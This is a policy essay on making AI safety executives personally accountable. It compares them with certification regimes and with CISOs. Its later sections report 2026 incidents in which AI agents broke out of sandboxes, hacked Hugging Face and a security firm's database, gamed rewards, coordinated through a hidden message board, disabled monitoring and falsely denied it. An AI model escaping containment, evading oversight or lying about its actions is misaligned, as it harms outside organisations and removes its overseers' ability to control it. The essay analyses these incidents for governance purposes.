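The regime can penalize an executive for relying on someone else's assurance without checking it closely enough. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which promptly failed, affecting a large share of its 5.2 million customers. The chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier in the same banking group to build and run the system. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other regulator, fined him £81,620 for failing in a specific duty to check,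 not merely because the launch went badly. It found that he hadn't made sure TSB got enough assurance that the supplier was ready, and it thought he should have questioned the supplier's assurances more closely.

A head of safety who accepts an outside tester's one-page letter as assurance that a model is safe would be in a similar position. But Abarca ran the bank's technology, while many heads of safety don't run the launches they assess.

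When the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed firms in 2020, about 95% said the regime was improving how people in the industry behaved. The firms may have answered favorably because the Authority supervises them. The regulators have fined only a handful of senior managers, which could mean that managers now take more care or that such cases are hard to prove.

### Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley

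The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has produced better evidence on certification. Since 2002 it has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the United States to certify the company's quarterly and annual reports. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

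In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices hardly responded to whether a company's executives had certified, possibly because investors already knew which accounts to doubt. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that bank shares did rise on certification. Banks' accounts are hard for outsiders to judge, so investors may have learned more from a signature. An AI developer's safety tests are also hard for outsiders to judge, so the result for banks may be more relevant.

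Share prices reflect investors' beliefs, so they can't show whether executives behaved better. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied how companies managed their reported profits in a 2008 paper. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies had increasingly inflated profits through accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that more customers would pay their bills. They did this less after the act passed, but they did more to change the business itself to hit profit targets, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The statements that executives signed may have become more accurate while some of their business decisions got worse.

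The study can't isolate the effect of the signature, because the same act tightened the rules for auditors and the collapse of Enron had already caused widespread alarm. It still suggests a risk for AI. If executives had to certify that a model passed a particular test, staff might train the model to pass it, and the certificate would be true even if the model were no safer.

The threat of prison is also weaker than it looks. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged with false certification. All five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to their part in a $2.7 billion fraud. Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

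### From a signed statement to three contacts

In 2024, California came close to requiring AI developers to sign what its legislature summarised as "an annual certification under penalty of perjury". The requirement was in an early draft of SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. Opponents argued that it could send people at AI companies to prison, although perjury requires a wilful lie. The legislature removed the clause that August before passing the bill.

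The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), changed the certification to a "statement of compliance". It required the developer to send the statement to the Attorney General within 30 days of a model's first release or use, and then every year. The statement had to be "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer", so a head of safety who ranked below the chief technology officer couldn't have signed it alone.

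The certification had to include the officer's assessment of what critical harms the model might cause, and of the risk that the company's safety protocol wouldn't prevent those harms even if everyone followed it. The second assessment would have stopped the officer from treating compliance as proof of safety. The officer also had to describe how they had verified compliance, including what they had read, what tests they had relied on, and how to contact any outsiders who had helped.

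The bill also required the developer to designate "senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance by employees and contractors". An outside auditor would assess how much power those people had in practice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). SB 53 requires neither the signed statement nor the designated personnel.

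New York made a similar retreat within a single law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The requirement was fairly weak because it included no signature and no penalty for those people. The developer could have redacted their names from the published protocol to protect employees' privacy, though the Attorney General could still have asked for them.

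Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the protocol with a "frontier AI framework", a term borrowed from California. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", a requirement a developer can meet by describing its committees.

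The amended act does require a large developer to name people, but only as contacts. The developer must file a disclosure statement that lists a first, second and third point of contact "responsible for receiving inquiries", a job that a junior lawyer could do. The new office that will collect these statements belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which also enforces the cybersecurity rule, as Mondaq points out. The department will therefore get a compliance statement signed by the chief executive of a small insurer, but a list of contacts from the developer of a model that can break into that insurer's network.

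The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It calls on developers to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", and separates four jobs: overseeing how the company handles risk, managing the risk, supporting and monitoring the managers, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. This part of the code follows the three lines model.

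The code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This clause is useful because Jan Leike's complaint at OpenAI was about computing power. But nobody has to certify anything personally, and the EU's AI Act provides for fines on the developer, not on its executives. The European Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

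OpenAI's governance framework makes two of its legal entities responsible for compliance and names no individual, so it probably would not have satisfied the first version of the RAISE Act. OpenAI promises to document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would stop holding. That document is very close to a risk acceptance, but the framework doesn't identify who signs it. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of launch approval, and that framework gives the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. A reader of both still wouldn't know whether Altman had delegated the decision on a particular launch. If a regulator fines OpenAI OpCo LLC, the shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who accepted the risk may lose nothing.

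### The bills of 2026

By August 2026 three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. Members of Congress had their own proposals, which relied mostly on outside auditors. The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have licensed private organisations to check large developers every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

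The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an outside lead auditor would certify the results of an annual audit of whether a large developer followed its own framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside organisation would also judge at least twice a year whether the framework is good enough. Its lead partner would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the organisation has no conflict of interest. The bill's sections on audits and assessments require no matching signature from an officer of the developer.

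An auditor has less reason than an executive to want a launch to go ahead. But auditors depend on what the company shows them, and under this bill the licensed organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it committed wilful misconduct. The people with the most information and the most control would work at the developer, and the bill would not require them to sign the certification.

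Like SB 1047, the bill would require the annual auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". This clause is more useful than it looks, because an auditor could ask the head of safety which recommendations the chief executive had rejected and whether the team got the computing power it requested, and a redacted version of the answers would become public.

Three other proposals also target companies, and none appears to give a named executive a personal duty to certify or to take reasonable steps. The AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would make developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence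 Safety Act* (2026) would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

### Care, control and a standard

Lawmakers may have been right not to require certification by a named executive. The case for requiring it has three premises: that a named person takes more care, that that person can control the result, and that there is a standard to certify against. If any premise is false, a signature may produce only paperwork or someone to blame.

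There is modest evidence that certification makes executives more careful. Accounting estimates improved after Sarbanes-Oxley, and British firms report better behaviour. Signing probably does little by itself, and any extra care more likely comes from knowing that someone may check. A 2012 study found that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top rather than the bottom, but it failed to replicate, and the journal retracted it in 2021 because some of its data looked fabricated.

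Critics reply that executives will protect themselves rather than the public. Many chief executives responded to Sarbanes-Oxley by making their subordinates sign internal certificates, to have something to point to if anything went wrong. This is partly self-protection, but it can also help. If a test didn't take place, an engineer who has to sign that it did will probably say so, and someone who can delay the launch will then find out.

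A related worry is that once the company has named one person, everyone else will relax. The British regime deals with this fairly well because it names several people, including those who run the business. The worry would be justified if a law named only the head of safety.

The premise about control is weaker for AI, and it doesn't always hold even for CISOs. When New York proposed its amendments, the securities industry association SIFMA (2023) and a group of large banks objected to new requirements on disaster recovery and data retention that weren't limited to cybersecurity. They pointed out that the CISO had to certify compliance with the whole rule, which could now cover other departments' work. A head of safety who can only advise on launches would have the same problem, but worse. Even the people who train a new model don't fully control how it behaves.

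A law can deal with most of this by limiting what the person signs for. A head of safety can't guarantee that a model will never deceive a user, but can make sure that the deception tests took place and that the published results match the real ones. A duty to take reasonable steps is limited in a similar way, because it depends on what someone in that position could have done. A duty to certify can also give the executive more control, because once a company needs a signature, the person who provides it can ask for things in return, as New York's CISOs can.

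The hardest problem in certifying that an AI model is safe is the lack of a standard to check it against. New York's cybersecurity rule contains many checkable requirements, such as whether the company tests its defences every year and asks remote users for a second proof of identity. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An executive could have an opinion on whether a model meets that definition, but could hardly certify it as a fact.

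Executives could instead certify that the company had followed its own framework. That claim can be checked if the framework is specific, but like the ban on false statements, this duty encourages vagueness, because a developer that promised only "appropriate testing" could certify compliance every year. To prevent this, SB 1047 would have required protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check them. The FRONTIER Act would direct the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Until such requirements exist, a certificate should cover facts, such as which tests staff ran and what they found, and leave out any claim that the model is safe.

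### A 10 percent doubt

Suppose a state requires each developer to certify every April that it followed its framework during the previous year. One developer's framework requires an expert test before every launch. It had ten launches that year, and the record of one test is missing. The engineer who was supposed to run that test has left, but colleagues think it was run. The executive who has to sign thinks there is a 10% chance that it wasn't, which would make the certification false.

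The executive can sign, qualify the statement by disclosing the missing record, or refuse. Suppose that a false statement has a 40% chance of being discovered, and that discovery would cost the executive $3 million in legal fees and lost earnings. Given the 10% chance that the statement is false, signing has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.4 × $3 million, or $120,000. Qualifying the statement annoys the chief executive and costs $50,000 in bonuses. An executive who refuses may lose the job, so assume that refusing costs $600,000. Before choosing, the executive can also spend $10,000 worth of time tracing the engineer and searching old files, which we assume will settle whether the statement is true.

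| Choice | Expected personal cost |
|---|---|
| Sign without checking | $120,000 |
| Qualify without checking | $50,000 |
| Refuse | $600,000 |
| Check, then sign if true or qualify if false | $15,000 |

Checking is the cheapest choice because it will probably clear up the doubt. It costs $10,000, plus a 10% chance of an admission that costs another $50,000. Without a certificate to sign, the executive would have had little personal reason to look for the missing record. These numbers are invented and leave out conscience, but they illustrate the incentives.

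Until New York introduced the acknowledgment, executives there in effect had no option to qualify. Without that option, an executive whose check finds a failure has to refuse to sign or knowingly lie, so checking has an expected cost of $10,000 plus 10% of $600,000, or $70,000. That is still less than the cost of signing without checking. But if the chance of exposure were 20% instead of 40%, signing without checking would cost only $60,000, and the executive would do better not to check. Allowing people to admit a failure makes them more willing to find out whether there was one.

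Larger penalties don't always help. If certifying a false statement would personally cost an executive $30 million, and checking can't establish whether a statement is true, it would be cheaper for the executive to qualify any statement with more than about a 0.4% chance of being false. Regulators would receive pages of defensive qualifications and struggle to find the serious ones.

The wording of the certificate also affects whether an executive with doubts can sign it. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, officers certify based on their knowledge, so an officer who honestly believes a statement is true can sign despite a small doubt. New York requires enough documentation to demonstrate compliance, so an important missing record might rule out a certification even if the executive is 90% sure the company complied. But the executive can't honestly acknowledge noncompliance either, because the company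 probably did comply. A certificate for AI developers should let the signer state that the company doesn't know whether it complied and explain how it will find out.

Small doubts about individual launches also add up. If each of the ten launches had an independent 10% chance of a skipped test, the chance that the company had run every test would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An executive could be fairly confident about each launch and still sign a statement covering all ten that was probably false.

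### Chief executive or head of safety

The chief executive is the better choice if only one person signs. At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate makes the launch decision, and at any developer the chief executive can give the safety team more time, staff and computing power. EU law also gives a bank's management body the "ultimate responsibility" for its computer systems and lets it delegate only the work (Springlex, *Article 5 Governance and organisation*). FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, reached a similar conclusion from discussions with people who manage risks such as fraud and system failure. It found that ownership of a risk works best with the decision-makers closest to where it arises, while a second team of experts oversees and challenges them.

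But a chief executive who signs alone can deny knowing the facts, as Scrushy did, while the head of safety does know them, or should. A head of safety who signs alone would answer for a launch that someone else chose. Executives might also look for a head of safety who signs easily. Joe Sullivan and Timothy Brown got into legal trouble over what they hid or were accused of misstating, and a head of safety would have similar reasons to refuse to sign for decisions they couldn't influence.

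The chief executive and the head of safety should sign different statements. The chief executive would certify that he or she had read the test results, accepted the remaining risk, and either given the safety team what it asked for or listed what it didn't get. The head of safety would certify that the results were complete and accurate, and would list any recommendation the chief executive had rejected. Neither would have to vouch for something the other controlled. The head of safety still couldn't stop a launch, but the regulator would learn about a serious disagreement from a filing instead of a resignation letter.

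Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer already both approve each risk report, but they do so jointly and don't certify it to an authority. Separate statements from the two executives would be a small change for Anthropic. The change would be larger for OpenAI, which would first have to decide who would sign.

Companies would object that such filings could reveal trade secrets or help criminals. SB 53 already lets developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and they could file these statements confidentially too. The head of safety would also need protection against dismissal for listing disagreements, such as Article 41's requirement that the board approve before a platform removes its head of compliance.

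Turnover would also complicate certification. If OpenAI had needed a signature from its head of preparedness in April 2026, Dylan Scandinaro, who had started that February, would have had to certify the company's conduct in 2025, when the post was mostly empty. UK banks must take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information they need for the job, and many do this with a written handover from the previous manager. A new head of safety should ask for the same before signing anything about the year before they arrived.

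## Where the comparison with CISOs fails

New York can ask a CISO to sign for a bank's security partly because security managers have decades of breaches, published standards and trained auditors to draw on. Heads of safety have much less of this, and parts of their job have no equivalent in a CISO's. Six differences between the two jobs weaken the lessons of the CISO's history. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and some later weakened the monitoring that should have caught them. Those incidents help show which differences are serious.

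### The break-ins

OpenAI's case began in May, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By late May some had used the server to reach the internet, which OpenAI hadn't allowed. In July, during tests of hacking skill that ran without the usual safeguards, agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

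Staff had seen warning signs. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alarm led responders to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. When the server failed in early July, the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

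After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four break-ins by Claude models, the earliest in January. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic was most concerned about its model Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

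A Meta model also hacked an outside system after a testing company's configuration error, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In October, one OpenAI agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team, and another removed a monitor and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

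### The company's own product

A CISO mainly defends the company against outsiders. When the CISO's testers find a flaw, fixing it takes the product team some time, but the product usually still does everything it did before. A head of safety may have to object to something the product does well. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face because they were persistent and good at finding software flaws, and customers pay for both qualities. Microsoft's bug bar worked partly because developers could fix a flaw without making Windows less useful, so it is a weaker guide to handling a dangerous ability.

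But CISOs at software companies also judge their employer's product, and it may be easier to limit a dangerous ability than to remove it. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. So a head of safety can sometimes ask the company to change how it runs a model rather than give it up. This is only one test, though, and a thief with the weights could run the model without that software.

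### No record of catastrophe

CISOs can learn from breaches at other companies. The 2025 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches covered more than 12,000 confirmed cases, so a CISO who wants money for a new login system can show how often intruders use stolen passwords. But a head of safety who fears that a model will help someone start a pandemic has no past cases to cite.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, no AI model has caused harm on the scale that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes. But if the risk were the same each year, even a 53% annual chance of catastrophe would leave a 5% chance of four years without one, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record therefore rules out only annual risks above about 53%. It is even weaker evidence about next year's models, which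 will be more capable.

A head of safety can't reasonably wait for a loss like Citicorp's before asking for authority, but near misses can provide some of the evidence that such a loss would. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the Hugging Face break-in as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish. Less serious cases are more common. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, documented 44 incidents in which agents at four developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. In September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

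A rate of incidents is more useful than a count. Anthropic's July review found three incidents, involving six test runs, among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. But many of those runs may have had no connection, so the rate among runs with a connection could be much higher. Nobody knows how well any of these rates would predict a catastrophe.

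### Disputed tests

A security auditor can check a company against a published list of controls. The payment card industry's standard, for example, covers how shops protect card numbers and how often they scan for flaws. Security staff also share a public catalogue, CVE, which numbers each known software flaw so companies can tell whether they have found the same one. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its software, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other unsafe behaviour by its models.

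Developers have no agreed way to measure whether a model will behave well. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. When the company later simulated the situation Mythos 5 had been in, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure how worrying the 30% is, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The company considers the design of representative alignment tests an open research problem.

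People who have seen what a model did can also disagree about whether it reached a threshold. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of OpenAI's rules, the models that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about this.

These disputes weaken the case for copying security's audits and certificates, which depend on a standard. Even a standard doesn't guarantee a useful audit. Target passed its card security assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking its customers' card numbers.

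An auditor can also do useful work without an agreed test of good behaviour by finding out who knew about a problem and what they did, but it must be able to examine the right period. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period left out the sighting in late May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Anthropic's agreement with METR is better because it covers records outside the dates of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

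### Harm to people with no contract

Many of the people a CISO protects have some leverage over the company. Customers can leave, and large ones often ask for evidence of good security before signing a contract. But Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and people who died in a pandemic might never have heard of the developer whose model helped cause it.

The lesson about risk acceptance is weaker when the risk is to strangers' lives. A chief executive can reasonably accept a risk to the company's money on behalf of its shareholders, who chose to invest, but has no similar authority to accept a risk on behalf of strangers, even by signing a form.

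Strangers may not even learn about an incident. Later that summer, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. The EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents taking over a wiki doesn't fit neatly into either category.

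Most of the people whose data intruders took from Equifax, a credit bureau, had never chosen to deal with it. Regulators still obtained a settlement of at least $575 million in 2019, so the law can give people some protection even if they have no contract with a company. The comparison is weaker for the gravest AI harms, because money can partly make up for a stolen identity but not for a death, and a developer might not have enough to pay the families of those killed.

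### Safety research that makes products better

Alignment work often makes a product better, because customers want an agent that follows instructions, whereas a CISO rarely makes a product more attractive by tightening its password rules. OpenAI describes alignment in its technical report as central to "useful and trustworthy AI". The people who lead alignment work are often researchers, who have a professional interest in building better models.

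The lesson that a reviewer should be outside the department under review is harder to apply at AI developers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows what alignment staff can do from inside. In February the company discarded three days of training after staff noticed a model gaming its rewards. In April it began a freeze of about a month on changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

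Anthropic also tested what happens without this work. It trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat, then placed the model in simulations of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The result supports Mark Chen's case for involving safety staff early.

The commercial value of alignment can also help its leader get staff and computing power. But the interests of safety and product development can still conflict, because a model that cheats may look more capable until somebody notices. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings that training environments were flawed. The reviewers may have been overworked, since the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Still, someone who didn't need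 those environments for the next training run should have checked a sample of the dismissals.

### Danger before a launch

Microsoft could leave its final security review until a few months before release because unfinished software usually does little harm to outsiders. OpenAI's research model, however, caused harm during a test. Nobody planned to launch it, so a head of safety could not have prevented the harm even with the power to veto every launch. Of the six differences, this one most weakens the lessons about launch authority.

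However, CISOs have authority over more than launches, and that wider authority applies well to training and internal use. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. OpenAI's 2026 slowdowns affected training as well as releases. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that its April effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its models' break-ins occurred.

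The power to stop a test is also useful only if someone recognises the danger. When OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June, they knew agents were also using the server as a route into other parts of the network. Some hacking may have seemed normal to them in a test of hacking skill. An alignment researcher might have been more worried that agents with separate tasks were cooperating without permission.

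### Whose failure it was

Some security experts see the break-ins mainly as failures of containment, which would make them the CISO's responsibility. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that long-standing security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Michael Dalton of OpenAI said at a security conference that agents are limited by the permissions they can obtain and the systems they can reach, so controls on both remain vital, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as planned.

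But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports this view. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the model had no need to escape, but it still created fake online identities to try to pressure people into approving malicious code. A stronger sandbox might have limited the damage, but it wouldn't have reduced the model's tendency to act this way.

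In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. After more tests, it revised this view and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. This revision moved some of the responsibility from the people who configured the tests to the people who trained the models.

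| Incident | Failures on the CISO's side | Failures on the head of safety's side |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in the package server gave agents a way out | Training rewarded some cheating, and the test included tasks no model had solved |
| Claude models in outside tests | A partner left the internet connected | Models ignored evidence that their targets were real or off limits |
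| OpenAI agents and their monitors | Agents were able to disable monitoring | Agents took routine instructions as permission, and one gave a false denial |

The hacking test at OpenAI had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Whoever chose the tests, probably the preparedness staff, could have removed impossible tasks or given the agents a safe way to give up. A CISO would have had little reason to check whether a test could be solved.

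Monitoring also needs both the CISO and the head of safety. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A CISO who treated such a monitor like an ordinary alarm could be badly misled.

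OpenAI's leaders might have stopped the July tests if the team that saw the message board in May had explained its importance to them. The company now plans to specify which teams must respond to such incidents and who can pause or restart the work. Either the CISO or the head of safety should be able to stop a dangerous run, and both should have to agree before it restarts. Otherwise, the CISO could repair the server and approve a restart without knowing that the agents would look for another way out.

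### Trust and safety, and model weights

The comparison with CISOs works much better for heads of trust and safety. Their opponents are usually outsiders who break the rules on purpose, as intruders do, and who attack often enough for staff to measure whether a new detector works. Most of the work comes after launch, so the lack of a launch veto matters less. The two jobs differ more when a rule is controversial, because people disagree about which political or sexual content a model should produce, while almost everyone agrees that criminals shouldn't steal passwords.

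Protecting the weights is largely ordinary security work. Anthropic's April effort reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights, and it set computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. A CISO would know how to do both. But unlike the data a CISO usually protects, a model may itself try to get out, so the CISO needs advice from alignment staff about how it might behave. A theft is also harder to put right, because a developer can't cancel a stolen copy of a model the way a bank cancels a stolen card.

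### Bank risk officers, aircraft engineers and biosafety committees

A head of safety judges the company's main product, so a bank's chief risk officer is a better comparison than a CISO, because banks make money by taking risks. In 2011 American regulators advised banks to have financial models checked by people who hadn't built them and had no stake in their approval. An AI developer could have its alignment evidence checked the same way. Formal independence isn't enough, though. In 2012 JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of a portfolio that went on to lose more than $6 billion.

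Safety engineers in aviation can't wait for crashes to learn whether a new airliner is safe. Under American and European rules, they have to show that no single failure would cause a catastrophe, and that any combination of failures that could is extremely improbable, which usually means a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers couldn't honestly calculate a probability that small, but they could adopt the rule about single failures. Anthropic admitted that its tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The rule still depends on good judgement about what counts as a catastrophe. Boeing let a flight control system on the 737 MAX rely on one sensor because it expected pilots to cope if the system misfired, and 346 people died in two crashes.

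Biosafety committees are the closest precedent for overseeing danger that arises before a product exists. The US National Institutes of Health has long required institutions that receive its money for certain genetic research to have such a committee, which must approve some experiments before they begin. At least two members must come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community, so people who have no contract with the institution also have a say. A committee couldn't examine every training run at an AI developer, but it could set the conditions for a class of tests, such as hacking tests run without safeguards.
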